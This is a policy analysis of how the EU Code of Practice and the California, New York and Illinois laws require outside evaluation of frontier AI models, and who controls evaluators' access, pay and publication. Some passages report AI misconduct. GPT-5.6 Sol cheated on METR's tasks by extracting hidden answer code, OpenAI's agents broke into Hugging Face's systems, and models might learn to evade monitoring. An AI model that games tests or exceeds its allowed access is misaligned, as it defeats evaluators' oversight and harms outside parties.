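# Legal mandates for external assessment of AI models and the bargaining position of evaluators

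## What do outside evaluators do, and what do they bargain over?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A few companies develop them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside oversight of these companies, treats a company as a frontier developer if it trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, for instance by training it further or giving it new tools. Developers usually publish a system card alongside a new model, a report on the training data, the tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a recent example, with chapters on training data, on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and on the model's ability to speed up AI research.

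*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a survey of 75 public system cards, traces 519 evaluations to the organizations that ran them and finds that developers ran 68% themselves. Outsiders ran some of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside evaluators can confirm a company's safety claims, bring their own methods, and add expertise. They are also useful because a company has a stake in how its own product scores.

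For years developers invited outside evaluators only when they chose to, but that has begun to change. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to outside evaluation, and an Illinois act requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. From here on, "mandate" means any provision that makes outside assessment a legal duty or a condition of a recognized route to compliance. Whether a mandate helps evaluators depends on who controls the terms of their work. Without a mandate, the developer can control nearly all of those terms.

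### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold. An auditor checks whether a company complies with a law or with its own published rules. The term "assessor" covers both.

In June 2026, for example, the California nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement (METR, 2026).

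An audit is a different job. Under the Illinois act, SB 315, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that includes a description of how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the developer must also retain a third party each year to audit its compliance. An auditor could check whether the framework contains that description without running a model.

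People in the field often fail to distinguish the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself uses "auditing" to mean both evaluating a developer's systems and practices against standards and verifying its safety claims. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, finds it odd to merge tasks like these. He distinguishes generating facts (for example, by testing capabilities) from analyzing evidence (for example, by reviewing a company's risk report), and he suspects that they need quite different skills. METR has done both kinds of work. It runs capability tests, and it has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

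Evaluators and auditors bargain from different positions. An evaluator needs the model, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards off, while an auditor needs records and people to question. The developer controls access to all of these, but an auditor is likely to be easier to replace, because more firms can probably check records against a written rule than can measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

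### Who the assessors are and who pays them

METR is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and its funders include the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it does accept free access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free model access as one example.

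Goodfire is a commercial vendor that builds tools for reading what goes on inside a model. In November 2026, OpenAI signed it up as one of four outside assessors. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi also relayed a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. OpenAI generally offers every assessor compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some decline, and payment never depends on the results, as a contingent fee would.

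Accounting and consulting firms come to AI evaluation from corporate audit and advice. In September 2026, Anthropic picked one of them, Accenture, to test its models and safeguards through Accenture's AI unit, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but in the long term it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

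Governments have their own taxpayer-funded institutes. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Developers don't control the budgets of these institutes, but governments have interests of their own. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* argues that executive-branch bodies have good reason to catch a model that secretly favors its developer but no such reason to look for one that favors the executive branch.

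### Voluntary testing before the mandates

The earliest report on METR's list of published evaluations, from March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude. Outsiders soon read more into this work than METR was willing to claim. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a short 2024 statement, describes the early tests as informal pilots. Companies had given METR some non-public access and computing credits, but METR did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it wanted.

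That same year, at a government summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included pledges to support outside model evaluations and external red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave in order to expose its flaws (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The pledges were vague, and the companies' later safety frameworks added little detail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues, who collected these phrases, also found that most outside testing has consisted of querying a version of the model through an API, a remote connection that lets testers see the model's answers but little of what happens inside the company.

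Access did deepen in some cases. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organizations read its raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. OpenAI also used outsiders in lighter roles, with subject experts trying out a model and filling in surveys, and reviewers commenting on its methods. When it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain, it ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders only to critique the method and results, on the grounds that few organizations outside the big labs could run such tests. OpenAI made changes in response, recorded which suggestions it adopted, and explained why it did not adopt the others. This is a reasonable way to use scarce expertise, but it let OpenAI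 decide when outsiders would produce evidence themselves rather than comment on its own.

### Five decisions

Any engagement between a developer and an assessor involves at least five decisions:

- who selects the assessor
- who pays, and how much
- who sets the scope of the work and the access that goes with it
- who may publish the findings, and who can hold them back
- who decides whether the assessor comes back for the next model

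The first and last decisions together make up the selection right. A law could give any of these decisions to a regulator, a common fund or the assessor. If no law does, the developer can make all five. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the better documented engagements, is a good example of this, partly because METR was frank about the terms. METR called the evaluation a way to prototype outside assessment without "a formalized oversight relationship".

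OpenAI could choose its evaluators because its own framework promised outside evaluation only where feasible. Some developers control more than the choice of organization. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that under the November 2026 agreements, OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of an assessor's team.

Payment is the decision that gives developers the least leverage over METR. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, but METR accepts none for its risk assessments, a policy set out in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR still relies on developers for the tokens it uses.

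METR and OpenAI split control over scope and access. METR used its own task suite and scoring rules. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about some internal incidents. When the cheating spoiled its measurement, METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It added that a test of this kind could not establish whether models were merely learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

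METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before it was published. There was an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

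So there is no sign that OpenAI misused its veto here. But the public had only an informal understanding to rely on, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how broad a written veto can be. Under those terms, an assessor's findings from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval before publishing. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an assessor cannot tell the next one what it negotiated, which presumably makes it harder for the next one to ask for the same.

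OpenAI did have METR return during one investigation, but each return required another invitation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit later went to investigate on site. Mother Jones reports that they had two days at first and were then invited back twice, for six days in all.

It is hard to know how much assessors soften what they write in the hope of being invited back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two of the state's new laws on AI auditors, as saying that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and names no evaluators, and she has a position to argue for. Still, it describes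 the incentive that the arrangement creates, and an evaluator who felt it would have little reason to say so on the record.

### Bargaining position

An assessor's bargaining position is its ability to obtain good terms on price, access, scope, time and publication, and to refuse bad ones. It depends heavily on each side's outside option, meaning what that side gets if the talks fail. A developer under no mandate can test the model in-house, as it already does for most evaluations, or turn to a different assessor. An assessor can wait for the release and test the public version, as METR has done with several DeepSeek models without the company's involvement. But if the model is closed, an assessor that waits gives up the guardrail-free version and the incident reports. Researchers who probe models on their own may also lose access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*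 (2026).

A legal mandate raises demand for outside assessments, but it doesn't necessarily improve an assessor's bargaining position. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1 million for an outside report, and three acceptable assessors could each do the job for $300,000. If the first asks for $800,000, the developer can go to the second, so the price ends up near $300,000. Now suppose a law makes the report compulsory, and the developer would pay $20 million rather than go without. The first assessor still can't charge much more than $300,000, because the developer needs a report but can get it from either of the other two. The first assessor's position improves only if the others are fully booked, fail to qualify, or refuse the same bad terms.

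Competition can work the same way on the terms that matter for safety. An assessor that insists on full access and freedom to publish must compete with assessors that do not. An auditor at the compliance firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market has to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If a law requires only a report, the developer has little reason to pay extra for a thorough one.

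Some assessors have a stronger bargaining position than this suggests. The same few organizations appear repeatedly in developers' system cards, so a developer that wants a respected assessor has few to choose from. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, though no audit mandate required it to (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Assessors also differ in how much they depend on developers. The discussion under Buck's notes suggests that Redwood Research, another nonprofit that has worked with developers, is fairly independent, since losing its official relationships with them would hurt it but not threaten its existence. Many assessors are small, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, and a small firm that depends on one developer's contracts could go out of business if it lost them.

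METR charges nothing, so it has no fee to lose and would gain nothing from a mandate that pushed up fees. It depends on developers for access and for permission to publish what it learns from that access.

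## What does the EU Code of Practice require, and who chooses the evaluator?

A company that signs the EU Code of Practice chooses its own outside evaluator, negotiates the price and decides whether to hire the same people again. The Code promises evaluators better access than most have had, but two exemptions allow a signatory to release a model without any outside evaluation.

### From the AI Act to the Code

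The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. (A provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market, usually its developer.) The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

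None of the four duties mentions an outside evaluator. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows either internal or independent external testing. So a provider can in principle meet Article 55 by having its own staff run every test.

The requirement for outside evaluation is in the Code. Article 55 lets providers rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write one. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which came out in July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity"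 for formal European standards, so CSET overstates the Code's effect when it uses that phrase. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Outside evaluation is therefore a condition of one recognized route to compliance, and a company can avoid it by taking another.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the European Commission's list. The safety chapter matters only for the most advanced models, so many of the 21 may never need it. The chapter's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

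The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, alone or with experts it chooses, and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

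These fines are for breaches of the Act, though, not of the Code itself. If a signatory skipped its outside evaluation, the Commission would still have to decide whether the company's own tests satisfied Article 55. The company would find it harder to argue that they did, having promised more, and the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that skips the evaluation therefore does risk a fine, but less directly than it would under a rule that no model may go on sale without an outside report.

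### The evaluation clause and its exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model in addition to the company's own testing. These tests are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before it puts the model on the market. The signatory must redo this assessment if its case for the model's safety no longer holds and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models. It need not repeat tests that are still valid.

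The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. The Code specifies four that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. An evaluator that is good at measuring autonomous software work may know nothing about pathogens, so a signatory may need several evaluators for one model. This helps specialists, because a firm that can test for large-scale manipulation probably has few rivals, even if many firms can test coding ability.

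To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in running model evaluations, and adequate information security. An evaluator that needs commercially confidential information must also have agreed to protect it. This condition is reasonable, but it gives the signatory some leverage, because an evaluator that rejects the signatory's confidentiality terms may not qualify. The Code does not specify how broad those terms may be, and OpenAI's contract excerpts show how broad a developer might want them to be.

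The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. Appendix 2 has separate tests for the two models. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The signatory must know enough about how the reference model works, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass these tests:

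- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behavior or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

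A smaller, cheaper version of an existing flagship will often qualify for the exemption. A new flagship that clearly beats the old one on biology benchmarks shouldn't qualify for biological risk, though it could still be exempt for manipulation if nothing relevant has changed there. The exemption makes sense because it saves scarce evaluators for the models that need them most. But the signatory applies the tests itself, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty, and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

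The Code is less clear about whether an exempt model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a signatory could disregard a minor gain at each of several steps, and the last model might be noticeably more dangerous than the only one that outsiders tested. One passage of Appendix 2 describes exempt models as having skipped parts of the full assessment, which suggests that they should not qualify as references, but no sentence directly rules them out.

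The second exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator even though it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and must justify the lack of an outside evaluator in its Model Report, the safety report on each model that signatories send to the AI Office.

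This wording matters for bargaining because the exemption depends on failing to *appoint* an evaluator, not on failing to find one. Suppose a qualified evaluator answers the public call and asks for €500,000 and the right to publish its report, and the signatory refuses both terms. Read literally, the signatory has failed to appoint an evaluator. But signatories also accept that they must interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that rejected the only qualified evaluator over a publication clause would struggle to reconcile that decision with this purpose. A dispute over price is harder to judge because the Code sets no standard for a fair fee.

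The exemption also weakens evaluators' bargaining position when they are scarce, which is when it should be strongest. Under a strict rule, a developer with a release date and only one available evaluator would have to pay almost anything that evaluator asked. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer can go ahead without one. It then has to make a more cautious risk decision, though it makes that decision itself, and include an awkward passage in its report to the regulator. Some companies would pay an evaluator well to avoid that awkwardness, but the evaluator can't be sure of it.

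### When is an evaluator independent?

The Code's glossary defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organization with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The definition mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this.

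An ordinary fee from a signatory probably doesn't make an evaluator financially dependent on it. Samwald and colleagues write of signatories appointing evaluators and supplying them with resources, and they don't forbid payment. If any fee disqualified an evaluator, signatories could use only those that work for free, as METR does, or those that governments fund. The drafters would probably have said so if they had meant this.

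Payment from a signatory matters more when it makes up a large share of the evaluator's revenue. An evaluation firm with revenue of €2 million a year can lose a signatory that pays it €100,000 and carry on, but losing one that pays it €1.6 million would probably close the firm. "Financial dependence" would mean very little if it didn't cover the second case. The firm stops being independent somewhere between 5% and 80%, but the Code doesn't set a threshold or specify how to count payment in model credits. The question will come up often if only 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, because a small commercial evaluator with so few possible customers can easily end up relying on one of them.

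The AI Office does not appear to have published any guidance on what counts as financial dependence. It could work this out in the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and which the signatories set up to apply the Code coherently. The drafters also asked the AI Office to supplement the Code with ongoing guidance. Without guidance on this point, the signatory makes the first judgment about whether an evaluator is financially dependent. The signatory has to explain its choice of evaluator in its Model Report "based on the qualification criteria", but those criteria are expertise, security and confidentiality. Read literally, a signatory can explain its choice without disclosing how much of the evaluator's income it provides.

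A strict revenue limit would favor large consultancies and donor-funded nonprofits over the small firms that make up much of the field. Accenture could probably take large fees from Anthropic without coming close to relying on them, while a small specialist might fail the test because of one contract. The limit would also not cover other ties, such as Accenture's investment plans with Anthropic and METR's reliance on developers for tokens and access, each of which could raise a question of operational dependence. METR's reliance seems easier to defend, because the Code obliges signatories to supply access and computing power.

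### What signatories owe their evaluators

Appendix 3.4 sets out what a team needs to evaluate a model, and Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to outside evaluators. A signatory must provide adequate amounts of the following:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, the chain of thought, and internal data such as activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer)
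- information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), relevant training data and past test results
- time to design, run and analyze the tests, with at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods
- computing power for long and repeated runs, plus engineering support, for instance to find bugs that make the model look weaker than it is

These terms are much better than API access alone, and they commit signatories to the kind of access that OpenAI gave METR as a favor. An evaluator offered only one week can also cite the time allowance in the text when negotiating. If a 20-day evaluation follows a 20-day public call, the signatory has to start about two months before release.

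The weak point is the word "adequate", because the signatory decides first what is adequate and may cut back access because of security risks. It can also require background checks for people who might gain access to the parameters of an unreleased model, the learned numbers that make up the model. The AI Office has some means of checking, since the Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or the signatory must arrange for the evaluators to give the AI Office this information directly. Evaluators would surely prefer to report it themselves, since they could then complain of too little time in their own words, but the signatory chooses between the two routes.

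The Code also requires outside evaluations to meet the same standards as internal ones, including sound methods, reproducible results and a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. This should stop a signatory from hiring a cheap evaluator to run a few easy tests, but only if someone at the AI Office notices that the tests were easy.

Signatories may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This protects the test questions, which are the evaluator's main asset. If a developer could collect them, it could train its next model on them, and a high score would no longer mean much. The rule is also one of the few terms in the Code that give an evaluator something to trade. A developer usually wants to know exactly where its model failed, so it has a reason to seek that permission. An evaluator in a strong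 bargaining position could make its permission conditional on, say, a right to publish.

### What the signatory still decides

A signatory doesn't need outside approval for its choice of evaluator, and there is no official list. The AI Office learns the reasons for the choice from the Model Report, which signatories normally submit by the time the model goes on the market. The Code doesn't regulate fees or address rehiring. A signatory can drop an evaluator after one critical report without explaining why. It can then hire a more lenient one for the next model, as long as the new evaluator is qualified and independent and the signatory explains why it chose them.

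Signatories must include any available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report, while respecting existing confidentiality obligations and letting the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". This limits what a signatory can do with an evaluator's report, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish. An evaluator that signed a contract requiring the developer's approval before publication has already given up much of that control, and the Code does not forbid such contracts. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. CSET criticizes this limited disclosure for reducing outside scrutiny.

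Evaluators who test a model after release get firmer rights than those who test it before. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, to its chain of thought if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" are exempt here too. Signatories must publish the criteria by which they choose among applicants. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against an evaluator for testing the model or publishing findings, provided that the evaluator follows rules on, for example, user data and public safety. A signatory's disclosure procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases.

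Appendix 3.5 contains no matching limit on delay and no ban on retaliation. Some difference makes sense, since an unreleased model involves more trade secrets. But it is strange to give evaluators weaker protection before release, when their work could still change the decision to release. If the 30-day limit applied there too, evaluators could cite it as the default when a developer proposed a veto.

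### How the clause took shape

The Code included outside testing from the first draft, and the provision was broader then than it later became. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which the AI Office might carry out as well as private evaluators. Outside experts might also review the company's safety framework and its safety report on the model. But the draft qualified the commitment with "as appropriate", and the drafters asked what makes a third-party evaluator suitable when the industry is so immature.

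The third draft made the commitment firmer. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) would have had signatories obtain external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before putting a model on the market, unless they could deem it sufficiently safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found the draft's safeguards weaker overall than the first draft's, but welcomed changes since the second that made it harder for providers to avoid external assessment. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, an analysis for the think tank cep, warned that the draft weakened earlier versions, including on external audits, and left the role of external evaluations unclear. Both judgments can be right, because a draft can narrow what external assessors do while making it harder for providers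 to avoid them.

Industry wanted the requirement removed. Technology trade bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, cites recital 114 to argue that the Act lets the provider choose between internal and external testing. It adds that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders can assess these risks, and that compulsory assessments would use up limited resources without clear benefit. It proposes that the Code only encourage outside assessment, and only when a model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available.

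The legal argument is good when applied to the Act itself, but weaker against a voluntary code whose signatories can choose another way to comply. The shortage of assessors was real, but it was a reason to phase in a requirement or allow exceptions. Assessment firms are also unlikely to build capacity for a service their customers can always decline.

Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. This was meant to give new evaluation firms enough certainty to enter the market. They compared purely internal testing to students writing and grading their own exams, and noted that EU law already requires outside checks on products as ordinary as syringes and boilers. They also argued that the law should make large developers supply safety evidence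 to small companies building on their models, because those companies can't demand it themselves.

Soder and Oueslati are less convincing when they cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that companies can't rely on internal testing alone. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, whom the companies paid, so those two scandals show the risk of letting a company choose and pay its outside assessor. Soder and Oueslati did propose a partial remedy, in which the AI Office would accredit evaluators and oversee their competence and independence.

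The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the final text kept the requirement despite discussions about removing it. Each side got part of what it asked for. The exemption for similarly safe models resembles the industry paper's condition about additional risk, and the failed-search exemption resembles its condition about available assessors. But a signatory can't skip outside evaluation merely because it has its own experts. The 20-business-day call matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati proposed, though the Code gives it only as an example of a sufficient search.

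The final clause also covers less than earlier drafts did. The third draft included "assessments, including model evaluations", but the final clause includes only model evaluations, and the commitment no longer includes the first draft's outside review of the company's framework. Signatories may still use outside auditors to check how they manage risk, where appropriate, and must arrange outside security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate. The Code therefore creates regular work for evaluators but guarantees very little for auditors. It has no accreditation scheme, so the signatory decides who is qualified and independent enough to test its model, though the AI Office may question that choice later.

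## Which US states require an outside audit, and on what terms?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, but only the Illinois act requires an outside audit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) make developers disclose how they use outside assessors, but a developer can comply with either law without hiring one. New York's act originally required an annual audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the act took effect. The Illinois act will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developers will choose and pay the auditor, and they can redact its report before the state receives it.

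### Disclosure without an audit

The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose corporate groups had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model might do this, for example, by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

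California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists third-party evaluation among the subjects that a New York framework must address. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any.

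This can still put some pressure on a developer, because journalists, customers and legislators can easily see if its rivals list several respected evaluators and it lists none.

A specific promise in a framework gives evaluators more bargaining power, because a developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework, as the Illinois act states explicitly. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk before release. Three weeks before a launch, the evaluator refuses to sign a contract that lets the developer block publication. The developer can look for another evaluator, delay the launch, or weaken its framework and publish a justification within 30 days. All three options have drawbacks for the developer, so the evaluator has a fair chance of getting a better contract.

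But developers write their own frameworks and can avoid this problem by promising very little. Commitments qualified by "as appropriate", like those in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, would be hard to break. The disclosure duty covers the extent of an evaluator's involvement but not the terms of its contract. A developer could truthfully report outside involvement after a week of API queries under a contract that let it veto publication. So disclosure gives developers a reason to have some outside evaluation, but much less reason to offer evaluators good terms.

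In late 2026 New York also launched a testing center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center will help DIGIT, the state's new AI office, review developers' frameworks. It doesn't depend on developers to pay it or invite it back. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act won't give it access to unreleased models. The center therefore has more secure funding than most evaluators, but less access than OpenAI voluntarily gave METR.

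### How New York dropped its audit

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the final law. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required third-party audits, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it in 2026. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, written around the time of the signing, still lists an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols.

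The amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the audit requirement before the act took effect, so no developer ever had to undergo the audit. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The maximum penalty in New York also fell, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois audit has no equivalent in New York or California law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

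In a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented the deal as building on California's law to create a "unified benchmark". California's law, SB 53, did not require an audit, which may be partly why New York dropped its own audit requirement. There was also federal pressure to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge burdensome ones.

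But a wish for uniformity can't fully explain why New York dropped the outside audit, because the final law still goes beyond California's in other ways. New York developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and their fees will fund the new state office that regulates them.

The act's two sponsors treated the outcome as a victory, and one of them, Assemblymember Alex Bores, called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors' side described "ferocious opposition" from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. The other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, tried to restore outside checks on 15 May 2026 by introducing a bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance, which the New York State Senate (2026) sent to its technology committee. Two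 days earlier, Illinois lawmakers had announced a bill with its own audit provision.

### Who may audit a developer in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

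Under section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has brought in such people for earlier work could therefore qualify without much expertise of its own. A group like METR has plenty of technical expertise, but it would have to show that it can run an audit to professional standards.

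The developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent, since no official has to approve the choice. If the developer hired an obviously unqualified firm, the state's attorney general could argue that it had not obtained the audit the act requires.

A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but in accounting it usually means something like shares or a loan. The rule would therefore stop a developer from hiring an auditor it partly owns, but probably not one that gets 80% of its revenue from that developer, because the act expressly allows developers to pay their auditors. The EU Code's ban on "financial dependence" at least gives the AI Office a basis for objecting to such an arrangement.

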